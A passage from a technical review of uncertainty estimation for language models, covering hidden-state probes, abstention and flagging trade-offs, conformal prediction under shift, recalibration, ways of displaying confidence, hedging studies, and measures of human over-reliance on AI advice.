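| Average hidden state | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The lookback ratio measures, for each attention head, how much attention the model pays to the question compared with the text it has already written. Probes trained on this ratio transferred well between datasets with the same format but performed close to chance when the format was different. They had probably learned attention patterns specific to the original format.

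Internal variance consists of just three numbers. One is the average entropy of the next-token distributions, and the other two measure how much the hidden state changes between layers. The simpler of these two is

V = 1 − ‖average of the layers' hidden states, each scaled to length 1‖.

V is 0 if the vectors at every layer point in the same direction and approaches 1 if they cancel out. A linear probe on three numbers has four parameters, so it is less able than a probe on a full hidden state to fit the peculiarities of one dataset. Its AUROC is lower at first but barely falls when the format changes.

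Internal variance may not be the best choice for every model. The figures for transfer to other datasets come from Qwen3-8B alone, while those for the same dataset average five models. Repeating the transfer test with Gemma 3 12B substantially changed the ranking of the inputs. The measures of change between layers were also unstable when used alone. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

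Long answers are a harder test for detectors. Srey and colleagues split generated texts about people, books, cities and other subjects into individual claims. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on similar biographies but averaged 0.62 on eight other sets. Average token entropy, which needs no training, reached 0.68 on those eight sets. Across the three models tested, probes trained only on short benchmark questions performed roughly as well as untrained methods, and no type of method was consistently best. Developers therefore have to test a detector on labelled answers from its intended use.

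### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

The simplest use of an uncertainty score is abstention, in which the system withholds every answer that is too uncertain. Yona and colleagues simulated this for a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. They drew confidence scores for 25,000 answers from two overlapping distributions, with right answers tending to score higher, and adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of the right answers.

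Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions, 750 correctly and 250 incorrectly. To reduce wrong answers to 5% of all questions, the threshold has to remove 200 of them, and it removes 390 right answers as well. The user sees 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers shown are wrong. The 5% figure is lower because it also counts the questions the system declined to answer.

At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the usual range for factual questions, about 28% of the right answers are lost (210 of 750). The loss falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

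If users want at most 5% of the answers they see to be wrong, the system has to withhold far more right answers, about 97% of them with the simulation's two distributions. That figure depends on the shape of the distributions at the very highest scores, where real scores may differ. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also lose different numbers of right answers at the same error rate. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the full curve of right answers kept against errors remaining, rather than reporting AUROC alone.

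They also plotted published results for frontier models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most models answered nearly every question and made many errors. Models with lower error rates on the questions they answered declined many others and gave fewer right answers overall. No model answered a large share of the questions with few errors.

### Why flags become less reliable as errors become rarer

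A system can also show a doubtful answer with a warning flag and let the user check it. The user then still sees the correct answers, but spends time checking the ones flagged by mistake. The number of false flags depends partly on how often the model is wrong, which AUROC does not reflect.

Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of right answers unflagged (its specificity). The table shows its results on 1,000 answers from three models with different error rates.

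| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are correct | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200 of 250 | 150 of 750 | 57% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 7.5% | 0.5% |

The share of flags that are correct follows from Bayes' rule:

share correct = (sensitivity × e) / (sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)),

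where e is the model's error rate. At an error rate of 10%, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. At 2%, it is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.196), or 7.5%. The detector is equally good in both cases. There are simply more right answers for it to flag by mistake and fewer wrong ones to find.

This detector is better than many real ones. Its 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88 if the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width.

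When 10% of answers are wrong, a user who checks every flagged answer finds an error about once in every three checks. When 2% are wrong, it takes about 13 checks. The flags still help, since checking answers at random would take about 50. But someone who finds a dozen false alarms for each real error may reasonably stop checking. For half of the flags to be correct at a 2% error rate, a detector with 80% sensitivity could flag only 16 of the 980 right answers in every 1,000, a specificity of 98.4%.

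More accurate models therefore need much more specific detectors to keep their warnings credible. Users of the more accurate model are still better off overall, since only 0.5% of its unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 2.7% for the model with a 10% error rate. This calculation assumes that sensitivity stays at 80%, but it may fall in practice because confident errors make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger.

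Error rates also vary by subject within one model. Using an automatic grader, Srey and colleagues found that 22% of Gemma 3's claims in one set of biographies were judged wrong, but only about 5% of its claims about books. If a detector had 80% sensitivity and specificity on both subjects, about 53% of its flags on biographies would be correct, compared with 16% on books. A single statement of the detector's reliability could mislead users on both subjects.

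### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold for flagging catches more errors but produces more false alarms. The best setting depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of missing an error and F the cost of a false alarm. If the probability that an answer is wrong is p, leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Flagging is cheaper when

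p > F / (F + M).

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should flag answers with more than a 50% chance of being wrong. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/21, or about 5%.

The rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability. If it isn't, a developer can try several thresholds on labelled answers and add up the costs at each one. In the following example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a false alarm costs 1.

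| Setting | Missed errors | False alarms | Total cost if M = 1 | If M = 5 | If M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag few (50% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | 50 | 45 | 95 | 295 | 1,045 |
| Flag more (80%, 80%) | 20 | 180 | 200 | 280 | 580 |
| Flag many (95%, 50%) | 5 | 450 | 455 | 475 | 550 |

Each setting is best for one of the three costs, although all three settings could come from the same detector and so have the same AUROC. The costs also depend on what the system does with a doubtful answer. Highlighting a date takes the user a few seconds, whereas passing the case to a specialist may take an hour, so referral justifies a higher threshold.

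### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that, unlike one based on estimated costs, guarantees a particular error rate under certain assumptions. For a multiple-choice question, it returns a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

The developer first collects a calibration set of n questions with known answers. A common score for an option is one minus the probability the model gives it, so less likely options score higher. The developer computes this score for the right answer to each question and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, that is the 90th score. For a new question, the system keeps every option that scores at or below the threshold.

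With a threshold of 0.9, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.1. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.75, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ordering. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general result, which holds when no scores are tied:

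1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration questions and the new question carries no information. The model does not have to be accurate or calibrated, but if its probabilities separate right options from wrong ones poorly, the sets become larger. A set of all four options always contains the right answer but doesn't help the user choose among them.

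The probability is also an average over easy and hard questions. If four-fifths of the questions were easy, a system could reach 90% overall by including the right answer for 95% of the easy questions and only 70% of the hard ones. The probability is averaged over possible calibration sets too, so with 99 calibration questions, the true coverage of one particular threshold could easily be 87% or 93%.

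### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

Conformal factuality (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the same idea to free text. It splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one, and removes those that score too poorly. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the remaining claims are true.

For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims. If an answer has true claims with reliability scores of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4 and a false claim with a score of 0.6, the cut-off must remove every claim scoring 0.6 or lower, including the true claim at 0.4. The developer then sets the final threshold high enough to remove all the false claims from the required share of calibration answers.

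If the method removes every claim from an answer, the answer still counts as factual because nothing false remains. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. They gave the models reference material and tested them on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. Their claim scores came from language models and smaller text-comparison models rather than from hidden states, but the guarantee works the same way, and has the same drawbacks, with any score.

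The guarantee failed when the calibration and test data were not exchangeable. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to text from smaller open models, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding enough such claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target, but the stricter threshold left many more answers empty.

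### When the model's settings change

The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models. Operators often lower precision (quantization) to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the researchers aimed for 90% coverage and ran the models at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit precision.

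When calibration used these same settings, average coverage was 90.2%. When it used other settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%.

The earlier example shows how temperature can cause this. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each option's probability before rescaling, which turns 0.75 and 0.15 into about 0.95 and 0.04. With the old threshold, the second option is no longer in the set, so the set misses the right answer if that option was correct.

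The effect varied in size and even direction between models and datasets, and in some cases coverage rose above the target. A developer therefore cannot correct for a change in settings with a fixed adjustment. One remedy Doula and Mühlhäuser tested is to calibrate separately for every setting the system might use and apply the most permissive threshold. This preserves the guarantee for each of those settings but makes the sets larger.

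When the questions change, the developer can instead give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this and reports better coverage than the standard method on MMLU when the subject changes. Reweighting requires relevant calibration questions, so if users start asking about a subject that the calibration set barely covers, the developer needs new questions with known answers.

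## Turning an internal score into something a user can read

A developer who has collected labelled questions to set a threshold can also use them to recalibrate the score before users see it. Chat models' raw scores are usually too high, and recalibration brings them closer to the observed share of correct answers. The developer has to do this before choosing how to display the score, because a colour or a hedge based on an inflated score misleads users in the same way as the number itself.

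### Recalibrating the score

The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the logits z by a single number T before the softmax:

c = softmax(z / T).

The developer picks the temperature T that maximizes the total log-probability of the correct answers in the calibration data. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) credits the method to Guo and colleagues, who introduced it in 2017 as a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, a 1999 technique.

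Platt scaling needs only the score itself, so it also works for probes and P(True). In the version that *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses, the corrected score is

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The slope a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, raw scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.6 become 0.86, 0.73 and 0.43. If the scores are already calibrated, a = 1 and b = 0 keep them unchanged.

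Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a step curve that never falls as the raw score rises. Suppose three equally large groups of answers score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 60%, 50% and 85% of them are right. Accuracy falls from the first group to the second, so the method merges the two and gives all their answers the same corrected score, 0.55, which leaves those answers tied.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on mathematics questions with five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows calibration error when the score is the average probability of the answer's tokens. GSMHard is a harder set of problems than GSM8K.

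| Model and questions | Accuracy | Raw score | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82% | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35% | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 96% | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81% | 0.190 | 0.114 | 0.034 |

Both methods helped in every row. However, Qwen3-8B's raw calibration error on GSM8K equals its error rate of 4.2%, which implies that nearly every answer scored close to 1. Recalibration cannot make a nearly constant score useful for finding errors. In another test, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of Qwen3-4B's P(True) scores from 0.058 to 0.032, but the fitted slope was −0.30. The negative slope reversed the ranking, giving higher confidence to answers with lower raw scores.

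Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples were enough for a large improvement. Hard questions needed fewer examples than easy ones, because a small sample of easy questions contains few of the confident errors that reveal overconfidence. The correction did not always carry over to other questions or models. An isotonic curve fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K lowered its calibration error on GSMHard by 0.21, but a curve fitted on GSMHard raised its error on GSM8K by 0.19. A curve fitted to Qwen3-4B raised Llama's error on GSM8K by 0.46. A developer who changes the model but keeps the old correction may therefore show users scores that are less well calibrated than the raw ones.

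### What each format keeps and loses

Once corrected, the score can reach the user in several forms.

| Format | What the user can still tell | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | The order of answers and the size of the differences | Where in the answer the doubt lies, and why |
| Colour band or label | A rough order | Differences within a band |
| Highlighted words | Where the doubt lies | The chance that the answer as a whole is right |
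| Hedged sentence | A rough level, and sometimes the place and the reason | The exact value |
| Withheld answer | That the score fell below a threshold | The score and the answer |

A percentage keeps the most detail, but people disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about possible designs. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. The sample is too small to establish how common each interpretation is, but they lead to different actions. Someone who takes 85%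 confidence to mean that 15% of the reply is wrong will look for the error, even if the whole reply is correct.

Percentages can also suggest more precision than the calibration data support. A figure of 85% based on 50 labelled answers has a standard error of about five percentage points.

Colour bands and labels avoid this false precision by discarding detail. In the earlier example, the three right answers scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones scored 0.7 and 0.3. A display that shows scores above 0.5 in green and those below it in red would show four of the five answers in green, including one wrong answer. The colours have an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.83 for the scores. More bands would preserve more of the ranking.

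Highlighting shows which part of an answer to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares giving one score for the whole output, one for each relation it states, and one for each token. Finer detail gives users more information but can overwhelm them. The token version displays the model's generation probabilities directly, so it can mark a word as uncertain merely because the model could have phrased the sentence differently.

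Hedges fit into ordinary conversation and can include a reason for the doubt, such as an ambiguous question, but readers interpret them differently. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, point out that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence. They had five people rate the confidence in each of 10,000 hedged sentences and discarded ratings far from the average for the intended level. Only 1,622 sentences kept three or more ratings. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, so this result overstates the disagreement among attentive readers.

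Hedges in a long reply also leave the user to decide which of the uncertain parts matter for the task and what to do about them in the time available (*U-Lens*, 2026).

Withholding low-scoring answers reduces the score to a yes-or-no decision. A developer who wants the answers shown to reach a certain accuracy should choose the threshold on one set of data and test it on another. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* divides the labelled answers into ten parts, picks the lowest threshold that reaches the target on nine of them, and measures how many answers in the remaining part pass that threshold.

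Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. A signal that appears only on request will therefore reach few people.

### What people infer from the text alone

Users who see no confidence signal have to judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They recruited 301 native English speakers living in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

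The researchers selected from the MMLU questions (for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2) and trivia questions (for GPT-4o mini) described earlier so that the models' internal confidence was spread roughly evenly over its range. This made hard questions more common than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the full set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table compares the participants' estimates with the models' internal confidence. The "matched" rows come from a later simulation in which the wording of the explanations followed the internal confidence.

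| Measure and source of confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched explanations | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC: people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC: people, matched explanations | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

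People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC about 0.14 to 0.19 below that of the model's internal confidence. They also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The calibration gap nearly disappeared for GPT-4o mini, partly because its internal confidence was too low, but it had the largest discrimination gap of the three models.

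The default prompt told the model which answer it had given and asked for an explanation, which left it little room to express doubt. Readers might get more clues from a reply in which the model reasons towards its answer. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations whose hedging and length the researchers had varied. Each explanation began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the phrase and the answer.

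Stronger hedges lowered people's confidence for all three models. Longer explanations raised it but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC averaged 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, with moderate statistical evidence of no difference between them. A long explanation can therefore counteract a hedge without helping users detect errors.

### Matching the hedge to the internal score

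Since people responded to the hedges, Steyvers and colleagues asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence p. Their rule uses two thresholds:

- if p ≤ θ₁, use the "not sure" explanation;
- if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂, use the "somewhat sure" explanation;
- if p > θ₂, use the "sure" explanation.

The thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM 2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. A GPT-3.5 answer with an internal confidence of 0.7 would therefore be described as "somewhat sure".

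The researchers simulated this rule using ratings from the second experiment, rather than testing it with participants. The hedges in that experiment had no connection to the model's confidence, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the participant had happened to see the hedge the rule would have chosen. In these ratings, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than with the default explanations, and calibration error was lower for all three models.

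The simulation shows how people react to individual hedges, but not how they would behave after using a system whose hedges were informative. They might learn to give the hedges more weight, or they might stop noticing them. The gains in the table are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on these same ratings. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, AUROC was 0.649 and calibration error was 0.203. Both are still better than with default explanations, but only a little over half of the improvement remains. A further experiment with 81 people used more varied hedges and gave similar results when the researchers applied the same kind of selection.

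Matching the hedges to the model's internal confidence helped participants recognize doubtful answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants did not know enough to correct a doubtful answer, and none could look up the answer or leave the question unanswered.

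### Why stated confidence departs from internal estimates

The two-threshold rule is useful because models often describe their own confidence inaccurately. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The entropy of the same models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated percentages did.

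Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes, neither of which they tested. One is training on human preferences, which may reward detailed, convincing explanations because people prefer them. The other is that a model that has already written an answer will continue with text that fits it, which tends to be a justification.

A stated percentage could be a simple readout of the token probabilities or reflect a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined this question through experiments on hidden states. According to the summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the model computes a confidence value while generating the answer, stores it in hidden states next to the answer, and retrieves it when asked. This value accounts for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do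 not explain. The same summary cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the direction for stated confidence in the hidden states is perpendicular to the direction that tracks whether the answer is right. A model can therefore contain useful information about whether its answer is right while its stated confidence varies independently of that information.

If stated confidence draws on information of its own, it need not always be the worse signal. This may help explain why the earlier comparisons with token probabilities conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the method of comparison can also change which signal looks better, even for identical answers. Tao and colleagues found no consistent ranking either. They asked models short factual questions from SimpleQA and used a small language model, trained on human ratings, to convert each hedged sentence into a confidence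 score. The table gives AUROC for a selection of their models.

| Model | Hedges, question only | Hedges, told to hedge if unsure | Stated number | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not reported |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not reported |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

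The stated number was the best signal for GPT-5 nano but barely better than chance for Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models may differ again, so a developer has to test the particular model and prompt.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

The second column of the table also shows the effect of prompting. Instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when unsure raised the AUROC of its wording from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20. The scores count a refusal as zero confidence, so some of this improvement may come from refusals rather than better hedging. The same instruction made little difference to GPT-5, but more reasoning before the answer improved its hedging.

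Researchers have used fine-tuning to try to make such hedging the default. Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 200 questions and converted the semantic entropy of each set of answers into one of five confidence levels. Larger models wrote sentences expressing the corresponding level, and the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 pairs of questions and sentences. On a different set of questions, Natural Questions, the AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 and calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Telling the untrained model to hedge produced a higher AUROC on SimpleQA, 0.66.

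Other fine-tuning results are also mixed. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 method that improved the calibration of hedges. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflects the agreement among its sampled answers. The preregistered experiment failed. A later change produced an improvement, but this is weaker evidence because the change was not preregistered.

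A third approach, activation steering, intervenes on hidden states in the way described earlier. The system adds a direction that controls how doubtful the text sounds, and adds more of it when the internal estimate shows more uncertainty. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* takes this approach, and Yona and colleagues include it among the promising early results. The system supplies the link between uncertainty and wording, so the model does not have to learn it. Steering does require access to the hidden states, and the hedges can be no more reliable than the estimate that controls them.

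### The case for faithful uncertainty

The studies by Steyvers and Tao evaluate confidence by whether the answers are right. Yona and colleagues argued in 2026 for a different goal, faithful uncertainty, in which a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty. A model that met this goal would use "I am confident" for answers it would probably repeat if asked again, and "I am not sure" for answers it might well contradict.

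*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes the usual way to measure how closely the decisiveness of each statement's wording matches the model's internal confidence in it. The score is 0.5 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Researchers sort the answers into ten groups by internal confidence before combining the results, so that they can fairly compare models with different ranges of confidence.

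One argument for making a model's wording match its internal confidence is that it is achievable. It requires only information the model already contains, whereas avoiding all errors would require a way to tell which of the model's beliefs are true. Another argument is that hedging preserves right answers. In the earlier abstention example, the system withheld 590 of 1,000 answers, most of them right. A system that hedged those answers instead would still show all 590 to the user.

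The user then has to deal with the 590 hedged answers, about a third of which are wrong. Faithful wording helps people see which answers to check, but it cannot improve how well the internal score behind it ranks answers. Yona and colleagues also propose defining a hallucination as a confident error, which would exclude hedged errors. Under that definition, a model could lower its hallucination rate by hedging more, without getting any more answers right. They acknowledge that uniform hedging gives the user no information, so they require each hedge to reflect the model's uncertainty about that answer.

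Yona and colleagues argue that hedges can be local, for example on one date or one line of code, in response to critics who might object that users prefer decisive answers. They regard training as a harder problem. The example answers are fixed, but the model's knowledge changes during training, so the model may learn a fact that an example answers with "I don't know." A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of using its internal uncertainty.

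Faithfulness can also conflict with calibration. Suppose a model gives the same answer in nine out of ten samples, but only 60% of such answers are right. Faithful wording would sound about 90% sure, while a recalibrated score would be 0.6, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to act on the answer. A developer can base the hedge on the recalibrated score, but the wording then reflects the model's past accuracy on similar questions as well as its own uncertainty.

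Neither faithful wording nor recalibration solves confident errors, which Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes". If a model repeats a wrong answer in every sample, perfectly faithful wording would present that answer without a hedge. Recalibration would lower its score only to the level of other answers on which the samples agree, and because most of those are right, the score would stay high. Yona and colleagues therefore think that, within the model, only better knowledge can fix such errors. A user who relies on the hedges alone will have no reason to check these answers.

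## What it means to override a model appropriately

A user who sees a hedged answer or a low confidence score still has to decide whether to accept the answer. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues showed that people who reject a model's answer may replace it with one that is even less likely to be right. A low score alone does not justify overriding a model, because the user also needs a better answer.

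### The override rule

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right and q the probability that the user's own answer is right. Both should take account of everything the user knows, including the model's score. If all errors are equally bad, the user should override when q > p. If they are not, let A be the cost of accepting a wrong answer from the model and O the cost of replacing it with a wrong answer of one's own. Overriding is better when

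(1 − q) · O < (1 − p) · A.

Suppose a model concludes that a patient does not have a disease, with a 0.8 probability of being right and a 0.2 probability of being wrong. If missing the disease is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary test, accepting the model's answer has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and overriding it by testing has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A doctor should order the test even though the model is probably right.

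Whether a user should override a model depends on the model's reliability, the user's reliability and the downsides of each choice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists people's perceptions of these three factors as influences on whether they rely on a model. An internal uncertainty estimate mainly helps users judge the model's reliability.

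A decision can follow the rule and still turn out badly. The usual definition counts it as over-reliance when a user accepts a wrong answer, even if the answer had a 90% chance of being right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that when nothing distinguishes a model's errors from its right answers, the best policy is always to go with whichever is more accurate on average, the model or the user.

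### Why trust ratings and agreement rates mislead

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, but trust is an attitude and doesn't always match reliance, which is a behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it is still the best option. People may also rely on a model to save time or effort. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated at only 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Neither measure shows whether the advice they followed was right.

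Agreement rates can also mislead, because a user can agree with a model without relying on it. Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone and gets 70 right. A model answers the same questions and gets right 56 of the 70 the user got right and 24 of the 30 the user got wrong, for a total of 80. Even if the user never looks at the model's answers, the two will agree on 62 questions, 56 that both get right and 6 that both get wrong. The user would appear to rely on the model fairly appropriately, "accepting" 70% of its right answers (56 of 80) and "rejecting" 70% of its wrong ones (14 of 20), without having seen any of them.

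### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To avoid this problem, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They count only the cases in which the advice could change whether the answer is right, and they compute two rates:

RAIR = (wrong first answers changed to right advice) / (all wrong first answers that met right advice)

RSR = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first answers that met wrong advice)

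Relative AI reliance (RAIR) falls when people reject a model's good corrections (under-reliance). Relative self-reliance (RSR) falls when they give up right answers for the model's wrong ones (over-reliance). Ideally, both would be 100%.

In the example, the user and the model disagree in 38 cases. The model is right in 24 of them and the user in 14. The table shows the results of different ways the user could respond to the model's advice.

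| User's behaviour | Right corrections adopted | Wrong advice adopted | RAIR | RSR | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0 of 24 | 0 of 14 | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Sees the advice alone | 12 of 24 | 7 of 14 | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Also sees a warning that lowers all reliance | 6 of 24 | 3 of 14 | 25% | 79% | 73 |
| Also sees a cue that separates the cases | 12 of 24 | 3 of 14 | 50% | 79% | 79 |
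| Accepts every answer | 24 of 24 | 14 of 14 | 100% | 0% | 80 |

The user who sees only the model's advice accepts half of its right corrections and half of its wrong ones, which is no better than tossing a coin each time they disagree. The user's accuracy still rises from 70% to 75%, because the model is right in most of the disagreements.

The general warning prevents four harmful changes but also six helpful ones, so the user ends up with two fewer right answers. A study that measured only over-reliance would count this warning as a success. Even the average of RAIR and RSR rises slightly, from 50% to 52%, because it gives both rates equal weight regardless of how many cases each is based on. The separating cue prevents the same four harmful changes and keeps all the helpful ones.

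Even with the cue, the user gets one fewer answer right than someone who accepts all the model's answers. The user's own answers are right 70% of the time overall but in only 14 of the 38 disagreements with the model (37%), so a disagreement is a reason for the user to doubt their answer. A user who adopted all the right corrections and none of the wrong ones would get 94 right.

Experiments show why both rates matter. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, reports that the explanations Schemmer and colleagues tested on 200 participants affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. Participants who saw examples accepted more advice, both good and bad. *Large language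 models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6% among physicians.

Researchers do not yet agree on how to classify these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares several schemes. When a person replaces their own wrong answer with the AI's correct one, one scheme calls this "correct AI reliance" and another calls it "beneficial over-reliance". RAIR and RSR can be calculated only if the person answers before seeing the AI's advice, which people who ask a chatbot something they don't know usually cannot do.

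### Relying too much and relying on the wrong answers

A low RSR can mean that people accept too much advice or that they accept the wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI:

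γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer).

They then compare four average scores:

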